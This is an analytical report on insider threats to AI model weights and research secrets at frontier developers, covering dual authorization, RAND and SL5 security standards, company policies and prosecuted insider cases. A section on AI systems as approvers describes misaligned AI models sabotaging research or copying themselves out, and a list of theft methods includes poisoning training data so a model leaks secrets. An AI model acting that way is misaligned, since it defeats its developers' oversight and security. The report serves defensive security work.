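The score of 5 for candidate placement is the most troubling for dual authorization, because a state that can plant one employee can try to plant another. Suppose a state makes ten independent attempts to place someone in a company's approver pool, each with a 20% chance of success. It has an 89% chance of placing at least one person and a 62% chance of placing at least two. Requiring a second approver then removes only about 30% of the risk. It would remove 99% if the two approvers each had an independent 1% chance of being corrupt.

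Loyalty may also protect a company less than its managers expect. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide who they work for and invent a purpose that suits the employee's beliefs. An employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive might agree to help what looks like a campaign for openness. Employees who believe they are doing good are less likely to report the approach, and a colleague who shares their beliefs may accept the same story. Shared convictions, like shared grievances, can therefore make two approvers more likely to fail together.

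Recruiters can also create grounds for blackmail by persuading an employee to do something small and improper and then threatening to expose it. Leib recommends promising forgiveness to people who come forward, which would weaken this threat.

RAND advises training employees to report suspicious behavior. It cites a US Department of Defense report, which found that people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information. This supports a reporting program, but nobody is known to have noticed anything in the other 60% or so. An arrest can also come years after the theft, so people may have noticed the behavior too late to prevent it.

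### Where RAND calls for several approvers

The framework first addresses insiders at SL3, where it also begins to require approval by more than one person. Several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each authorized copy of the full weights. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and it must be impossible for anyone to bypass this requirement. Security staff must review other sensitive actions before they go ahead.

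The engineer who wants to copy weights to a second cluster would therefore need more than one colleague's consent. Adding an executive from outside the engineer's team prevents two teammates from arranging the copy by themselves. But the executive is also a fixed participant whom everyone can identify in advance, which rotation is meant to avoid. At SL5, RAND recommends personal protection for executives and for people who handle sensitive material.

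RAND also limits how many people can reach the weights at all. Under its SL3 measures, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. The probability model shows what these limits achieve if p is 1% and employees are independent:

| Limit on people with access | Chance that at least one is corrupt | Chance that at least two are corrupt |
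|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

Reducing the group from 100 to 20 cuts the chance of at least one corrupt member by a factor of about three and a half, and the chance of at least two by a factor of about 16. Smaller groups therefore help dual authorization more than they help a system that lets each person act alone. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

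At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights can be approved only after a delay, for instance 24 hours, from when it was proposed. RAND is concerned about an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers and could propose and approve a change overnight. The delay gives other employees time to see the change and block it. It would work equally well against two colluding employees, if somebody else reads the proposals.

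RAND's SL4 measures for buildings require guards and electronic systems to ensure that no single person "or pair of individuals" can physically reach the weights without further approval or validation. Two colluding engineers would therefore still have to get past a third party. The NIST catalog is less strict and treats the approval of two people as sufficient.

RAND also calls for extensive screening every six months, starting at SL3, for employees with access to the weights. At SL4, it adds occasional integrity tests and a program comparable to the one for US nuclear weapons crews. RAND acknowledges that nobody knows how well integrity tests predict misconduct, but says some kinds of test have deterred it.

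### What the SL5 draft adds

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force formed in March 2025 to make it achievable. Its *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice at AI companies falls short and that, on the present course, SL5 will probably arrive too late for the first systems that automate AI research. RAND has meanwhile extended its framework from model weights to algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model.

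The Task Force's main product so far is a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published as version 0.1 in March 2026. It assumes an attacker in RAND's top category, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion, and its typical user is a company close to fully automating AI research. The draft covers theft of the weights, which was the only threat RAND considered, as well as sabotage and the protection of research secrets and model inputs and outputs.

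Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to list the actions that need dual authorization, with emphasis on operations involving the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. At least one of the two people must be a custodian, someone at the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels. The company can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between people or by using an approval system. People at the second-highest level must also sign an agreement acknowledging dual authorization.

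The draft calls dual authorization "particularly important given the limitations of private-sector vetting against sophisticated adversaries," which is an unusual reason for the rule. Having a second person compensate for doubts about the first makes sense for an employee who turns dishonest alone. It is less convincing for the state attackers the draft addresses, because a state that can get one agent through private vetting has a fair chance of getting a second one through. The first of the draft's main open questions is whether private vetting can ever be sufficient for SL5, and its authors invite evidence from organizations that have tried private or government vetting.

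The draft also has a two-person rule for buildings. All equipment and workstations on the protected network must be in specially constructed areas called Red Zones. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and only custodians may enter without an escort. Two colluding custodians would satisfy this rule, whereas RAND's SL4 measure would require someone else's approval before they could reach the weights. However, the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a later version could add RAND's stronger rule.

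### Does the custodian rule leave enough people to rotate?

Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's advice to consider rotating dual authorization duties but add no rule of their own. They don't specify how many custodians a company should have, how often pairs should change or whether a requester may choose the approver.

Requiring a custodian in each pair reduces the number of possible pairs. Ten people can form 45 pairs, but if only three of them are custodians, 24 pairs include one. If a company draws a new pair from these 24 every week, a corrupt custodian and a corrupt colleague have an 89% chance of being on duty together within a year, compared with 69% without the custodian rule.

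But the rule also prevents the 21 pairs without a custodian from ever authorizing a copy together. If any two of the ten are equally likely to be the colluders, the chance that a colluding pair gets its week falls from 69% to just under 48%. It falls further if deeper vetting has made custodians more honest than their colleagues. Allowing fewer pairs can therefore be safer, as long as outsiders don't know who the custodians are and can't concentrate on recruiting them.

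The Red Zone rule, by contrast, increases the number of custodians a site needs. If a site operates around the clock and the two people present are both custodians, it has to cover 336 custodian-hours a week. That takes nine custodians working 40 hours each, before allowing for illness or vacation.

Giving researchers access could require many more custodians. Researchers have to enter a Red Zone to use the protected network, so each needs either custodian clearance or a constant custodian escort. If one custodian can escort five researchers, 200 researchers working at once need 40 custodians on duty. At p = 1%, a group of 40 has about a 6% chance of containing at least two corrupt people, compared with 1.7% for the 20 people RAND would allow to make copies.

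A company can ease this conflict by separating clearance from authority. It could clear 40 people to enter the protected areas but allow only 10 or 15 of them to approve copies, which would be enough to assign approvers at random. The draft allows this but does not require it.

### Limits that hold when people fail

Both frameworks add a physical limit that does not depend on anyone's honesty, so two corrupt approvers could not override it by approving a request. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that stealing a model over the network would take impractically long even if nobody noticed.

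In RAND's example of such a limit at SL3, a researcher might have a monthly quota of one gigabyte of output from the machines that hold the weights. Some leading models were already a terabyte or more in 2024. One researcher would need 1,000 months to remove a terabyte, and two working together would need 500 months, or almost 42 years.

RAND warns against relying on the full size, because a compressed copy or part of a model may still be dangerous. It advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. Two colluders would then need a little over four years to copy that much. But RAND's example allows up to 50 accounts, and attackers who controlled all of them would need only two months. The company therefore has to limit the total for everyone as well as each person's share. RAND sets stricter limits at SL4, where the data leaving over all connections combined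 might be 5% of the model's size per year.

The experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously obstruct it. Thiergart and colleagues note that the limits work only if the model is much larger than the results researchers legitimately need to take out. If future models are small, or researchers need a lot of output, a limit will either block legitimate work or fail to prevent theft. The draft does not yet propose a specific limit.

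A data limit also can't stop an engineer from leaving with ideas they remember, such as a model's design, which is partly why RAND chose to concentrate on weights. Since larger transfers leave on encrypted drives, the security of the weights still depends on the people who authorize those transfers and carry the drives.

### When an AI system is one of the two

Dual authorization assumes that both participants are people. Thiergart and colleagues classify misaligned or compromised AI models, which may try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems, as a distinct form of insider threat. Their draft sets no measures specific to this threat, although they say that defenses against states would cover much of it and that later versions will probably address it. They also expect AI models to write and run research experiments, so AI systems may soon file many of the requests that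 people file now. A company short of approvers may want to have another AI system check those requests. If the rule only requires two accounts, a request from an AI agent and an approval from the engineer who directs it would be enough, even though only one person has made a judgment. Two AI systems built on the same model would also be a weak pair, because one flaw could affect both. A developer that wants the protection of two people therefore has to explicitly require two humans and treat any AI review as an additional check.

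### What developers have promised

RAND's framework and the SL5 draft are not binding. The draft acknowledges contributions from security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but states that this does not imply endorsement. Companies set out their commitments in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including these three. The policies specify which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to require new protections, including security measures.

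Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been the most explicit about insiders, because Anthropic specified which ones it did not cover. Version 2.2, from May 2025, included a security standard called ASL-3 for models above a certain level of danger. The standard covered "basic" insider risk, from people without access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a category that included anyone who had lasting access to those systems or could request temporary access.

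Under that definition, an engineer who files a request to copy the weights is a sophisticated insider, and so is an approver with access of their own. The standard therefore included no commitment about the people whom dual authorization is mainly meant to restrain. Anthropic's reported practice went further than its commitment. When it announced that it had put ASL-3 protections into effect the same month, it reported more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights and limits on outgoing data.

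The difference matters because a company can drop a practice without breaking a promise. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a comprehensively rewritten policy in February 2026. That alone doesn't show whether the exclusion survived, so the 2025 wording can safely be cited only for what Anthropic promised then.

OpenAI's clearest statement on multi-party approval, from June 2024, also describes its practice. Employees needed approval from more than one party to access storage containing model weights in the research environment, and access to sensitive resources expired after a set time. Expiry helps against insiders because a person who turns dishonest after a project ends no longer has the access they were given for it. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, describes security controls more generally and includes regular third-party audits.

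Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its policy. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could substantially help with a biological or cyber attack. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, so the SL2 recommendation would not require a defense against them, though the company may well have one.

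These differences make the three policies hard to rank. Anthropic openly stated the limits of its 2025 policy, readers need RAND's definitions to interpret Google DeepMind's, and OpenAI describes its approval system outside its safety framework. None of the three companies committed in its 2025 policy to rotate approvers or assign them at random. Each company also wrote its own policy and can revise it.

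### What the EU Code asks

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives people outside the AI companies more influence. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. The broad exclusion in Anthropic's 2025 standard would be hard to reconcile with this requirement if it described the company's entire security goal.

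For insiders, the Code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have or could reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights. It also calls for training, a channel for reporting insider threats, and isolation of AI models that might try to copy themselves out or sabotage work. Companies are expected to authorize only the people and software that need access to the weights, and to audit this at least every six months. The Code doesn't generally require a second approver, and companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective.

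A company could therefore follow the Code without dual authorization if it had another convincing way to stop a single insider. This flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers very different companies, but it makes signatories difficult to compare. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can at least ask why a company considers its measures sufficient.

### Who checks whether the controls work?

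Most of what the public knows about these controls comes from the companies that operate them, which publish policies describing what they have promised and security announcements describing what they say they have built. It takes an outsider with access to find a lapse like the unlocked server racks that auditors found at the NSA.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy called for independent checks of its security program, including tests by expert attackers, with findings reported to management. Such tests can improve security without giving outsiders any evidence of it. Thiergart and colleagues face a similar problem with buildings. Their draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify its Red Zones, and they list as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

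RAND's SL3 measures include a more informative test, in which the company hires an elite outside team, gives it the system's design and code and an employee's credentials, and lets it try to reach the weights. This shows what one dishonest employee could do. To test dual authorization against collusion, the company would have to give the team the credentials of two employees who can approve each other's requests. If the team then reached the weights without triggering an alarm, the company would know that the weights' security depended on those two employees being honest. It could repeat the test with different pairs and publish how many attempts succeeded, without revealing how.

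## What do insider cases at AI developers show?

The best-known criminal cases and lawsuits about insiders at Google, OpenAI and xAI have little to do with dual authorization. They concern what employees did, or allegedly did, with the access they had. None is known to involve stolen model weights, and neither prosecutors nor the companies have described an approver whom the employee had to deceive or recruit.

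### Two thousand pages from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centers used to train its AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cites trial evidence that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During the same period, he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founding another.

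Prosecutors alleged that Ding copied file contents into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Google learned of some uploads in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first. Ding told an internal investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work and did not plan to leave. He resigned the same month.

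The 2024 indictment alleged that a colleague helped Ding hide his absence from the office by scanning his badge at a Google building three times. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern and reports that Ding was in China promoting his company. The cited coverage does not report that the intern knew about the stolen files, so this is evidence of a careless favor, not of collusion in the theft. But the same favor would defeat a two-person rule that relied on badge readers, because the system would record two people in a room when one person had carried in both badges.

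In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but the trade-secret convictions stand. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his business network, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that he is appealing. The sanctions list includes five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

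Ding apparently needed nobody's approval to read the documents, and a developer could hardly require approval each time an engineer opens one. According to a later indictment, there were more than 1,000 files, or about 20 a week. If 500 engineers each opened 20 confidential documents a week, approvers would receive 10,000 requests a week and would soon stop reading them. Requiring approval only for uploads to accounts outside the company would produce far fewer requests, and each would be easier to judge.

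Automated monitoring should have had many chances to catch a theft this slow. If each of 1,000 uploads had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, the probability that none would was about 1 in 23,000. More likely, the uploads were not independent, and whatever let the first file through also let the rest through. Converting every file to a PDF in the same way could have had that effect.

### A recording device at OpenAI

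The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, is at a much earlier stage. Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They have not proved the charge, and he is presumed innocent.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found the device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The room had no camera, but according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to enter. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI says recorded him entering and checking behind the television. He had also allegedly left a bag elsewhere in the building with his wallet, his identification and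 a second recorder inside.

The FBI arrested him on October 9. He faces up to five years in prison, according to the AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, and pointed out that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI fired him, but said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

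Prosecutors charged only Alfozan. PJ Media, a partisan outlet, reports in *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026) that investigators also found questions about covert recording in a chatbot account linked to his spouse, but the complaint does not establish who typed them. Investigators have not said that anyone directed him or received a recording. According to a court filing cited in a Reuters article carried by NDTV, he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. A job offer could be a motive, but it does not show that the royal knew about the device.

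Dual authorization was no obstacle, because a person can record a meeting without filing a request. A locked door or a rule against entering the executive rooms alone might have helped, though such a rule is hard to keep in an ordinary office, where people need to clean the rooms and repair the televisions. The device was found within about two days of when investigators think it was installed, far sooner than Google discovered Ding's uploads. This may owe more to luck than to better security, since anyone could find a recorder in toilet paper.

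### Engineers who leave for a competitor

In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before he left. These are one company's claims in a civil suit, and a company that has just lost an engineer to a rival has reasons to sue besides the value of the files. Mint mentions a similar dispute between Apple and OpenAI over employees who allegedly took files to their new jobs.

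In its suit, xAI accuses one engineer of copying material he could already access, so again he would not have needed an approver's cooperation. Requiring approval for large exports could have made such copying harder, especially if the rule became stricter once an employee gave notice. But most people who plan to take files will copy them before giving notice, as Ding did.

Approval rules also can't cover what a departing engineer remembers. California generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to work for a competitor, so an engineer there can leave one AI developer and immediately join another. The new employer may benefit from the old one's methods even if the engineer takes no files and tries to honor confidentiality agreements.

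### Chip-industry cases with several participants

Cases with more than one alleged insider are easier to find in the chip industry. In February 2026, US prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with conspiring to steal processor trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. Two are sisters, and the third is married to one of them. Prosecutors allege that the engineers sent some of the material to Iran and photographed computer screens to avoid transferring files.

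In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets about the process that the chipmaker TSMC uses for its two-nanometer chips. One was a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron, which makes chip manufacturing equipment. According to the prosecutors, he wanted to help his new employer sell TSMC more equipment, so he obtained the secrets through former colleagues who still worked at TSMC and copied them by taking photographs.

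In both cases the alleged partners already knew each other, as the Walker spies did. But none of them is reported to have approved another's request. Instead, each partner reportedly added access to more material, or the insiders gave access to somebody who no longer had it. Photographing a screen gets around controls on file transfers. A second person in the room might prevent it, unless that person is an accomplice.

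In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee of the social media company Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors charged a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, in the same case, but he had left the country. Both could look up user accounts through their jobs. If the charges against Alzabarah are true, one government recruited two people at the same company, and a second approver is less useful when one party can recruit both approvers.

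### How much could OpenAI's employees see?

An insider who can already see almost everything rarely needs a partner. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said in a Reuters article, carried by NDTV in November 2026, that anyone with access to the company's code could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository and had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

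The five said some employees had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and had concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Three people added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only part of its code and no model weights. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. Two people told Reuters that the company had begun to change its approach. One of them said an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

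These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the critics mostly describe who could read the code, while OpenAI's answer mostly concerns what the code does not include. The critics are anonymous, and some of their complaints may describe practices that OpenAI has since ended, but the company did not deny having a large shared repository.

The number of people who can read a repository matters, as it does with RAND's limits on access to weights. If 1,000 employees can read it and each has a 0.1% chance of being corrupt, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. With 20 readers, the chance is 2%. A large, disorganized repository used to offer some protection because a thief had to know where to look, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

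Broad access also helps outsiders, who need to take over only one account to see what its owner sees. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and then reach internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. In late October another startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic's milder description of the data mentioned business contacts and basic account records.

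Restricting access can do harm beyond slowing research. The AZB reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute the company's account and worry that employees will find it harder to discuss AI safety. A developer that relies on employees to report suspicious behavior by colleagues has a strong interest in making sure they are not afraid to speak up.

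### Know-how that leaves without a file

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's work on model weights to the ideas behind the models. They define an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. An insight can be a training program with tens of thousands of lines of code or a trick that takes two sentences to explain. Experts they consulted thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

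Someone who steals a model's weights can run that model at once but doesn't necessarily learn how to build the next one. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has enough computing power and skilled engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a stolen method that halves a competitor's computing needs is worth roughly eight months of the field's progress.

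They list 44 ways to steal insights. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier report on weights and six are new:

- recruiting or questioning former employees;
- elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in a conversation that seems innocent;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- placing a recorder or camera inside it;
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder;
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

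The fourth of these includes hidden recorders in conference rooms. RAND published the list on July 20, 2026, ten weeks before OpenAI found one.

Several of these methods work on honest people. According to Mint, OpenAI's security training includes a scenario in which a spy brings a child to a playground and befriends an employee who is there with their own child. The employee has not agreed to anything and may never realize what happened, so the secret would be lost even if p in the probability model were zero. For shoulder surfing, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired testers saw sensitive information in 91% of attempts, about half the time in under 15 minutes.

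The five security levels for insights match the five classes of attacker in RAND's earlier framework, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists some of the measures most relevant to insiders.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
| ISL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Sharing research only with teams that need it; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
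| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments; limits on screen capture and USB drives; monitoring for unusual behavior |
| ISL4 | Leading state groups | Two-person or team access to the most sensitive insights; mandatory vacations and rotation of duties; searches at the exit |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | No staff shared between the most sensitive compartments; no remote work; a two-person rule for moving data between compartments |

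RAND requires several approvers for weights from its third level up, but two-person access to insights only from its fourth. The delay makes sense because people rarely copy weights, whereas researchers use insights all day.

The levels rest on the judgment of 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in May 2025 and half of whom sent in their views. They agreed that insiders and spies who work through people are among the main risks. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. The OpenAI case doesn't settle this disagreement, because soundproofing does nothing about a recorder inside the room, and shielding would stop it from transmitting but not stop somebody from coming back to collect it. Searching people and bags at the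 door would have been more useful.

### Could two people protect an idea?

Dual authorization works best when there is a definite act to block, such as the release of a file, which a copying service can be set to hold until two people approve. It can't stop a researcher from explaining an idea in conversation. If a company requires two people to be present whenever anyone opens a sensitive design document, each can prevent the other from photographing it, but both will know what it says, and either can later reveal it alone.

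The limits on outgoing data that protect weights are of little use for the same reason. An hour of speech, compressed for a phone call, takes up about 7 megabytes, and a transcript would be less than a hundredth of that size. RAND gives one gigabyte as an example of a monthly quota for researchers who work with weights, which would leave room for about 140 hours of recorded meetings.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, which divide the know-how so that few people hold all of it. Suppose 40 researchers all know a complete training method and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one of them is corrupt and can leak the whole method is 33%. If the company divides the method into four parts and ten people know each part, stealing all of it requires a corrupt person in every group. The chance of that is about 1 in 12,000, assuming the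 researchers become corrupt independently of one another.

There is still a 33% chance of losing at least one part, and that part may be the one that matters. But compartments protect the complete method in the same way that a second approver protects a file, by forcing a thief to find accomplices. They also have the same weakness, because a foreign state or a shared grievance that corrupts people in all four groups removes most of the benefit. Compartments hinder work more than dual authorization does, since research often advances when somebody combines ideas from different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest form, in which nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments, is particularly hard on AI research.

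Another of their measures, the canary trap, could help identify a leaker after the fact. Each person or group receives a slightly different version of a document, such as a training recipe with one setting changed. If a version turns up outside the company, the change shows where it came from. This works well against one insider, but two who compare their copies can find and remove the differences, or use a colleague's version to put the blame on somebody else. A company can make this harder by giving several people the same change and varying the groups, so that no pair sees every difference.

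### What can a handful of cases say about collusion?

In the cases at Google, OpenAI and xAI, nobody has accused a second employee of knowingly helping to take secrets. Three cases are too few to show that collusion at AI developers is rare, even if they were a random sample of all insider thefts and every accusation were true. If 60% of such thefts involved two insiders, there would still be a 6% chance that none of the three did. It would take a sample of 30 with no collusion to push the plausible share below about 10%.

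The known cases are not a random sample, because they include only insiders who were caught. Suppose there were ten thefts by individuals and ten by pairs, and companies discovered five of those by individuals but only one by a pair, because partners covered for each other. The public might think that collusion accounted for a sixth of thefts when it accounted for half. The bias could also run the other way, since a second person can confess, quarrel or make a mistake. Adding the chip cases would make the estimate worse, because this report includes them for having several participants.

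Randy Watt, a security consultant, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". Taken literally, this would mean that companies catch about one insider in seven. Watt gave no data for this claim in the article, and his firm sells threat assessments. His remark is best read as a warning that undiscovered cases probably exist.

None of these cases involved dual authorization, which limits what they can show more than their small number does. An engineer who can upload documents alone has no reason to risk asking a colleague for help, so these cases can't show how often engineers would ask if they had to. They do show that people inside AI developers are willing to take valuable information, at least in Ding's case, which is supported by a jury's verdict. They also suggest that thieves prefer material they can take without approval, although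 this may only reflect how much of that material there is.

Developers could learn more by pooling their records. In the earlier model, with p at 1%, about 1 pair in 10,000 is corrupt if colleagues are independent and about 11 in 10,000 if the correlation is 0.1. Ten developers with 300 pairs of requesters and approvers each would have 3,000 pairs in total. If they could detect every corrupt pair, they would have only a 4% chance of finding none at the higher correlation, so finding none would be fairly good evidence against it. If they could detect only half, that chance would rise to about 20% and the evidence would be weak. The companies would also have to agree to tell each other about their own corrupt employees. So far they have disclosed such cases mainly when a prosecutor or a lawsuit made them public.
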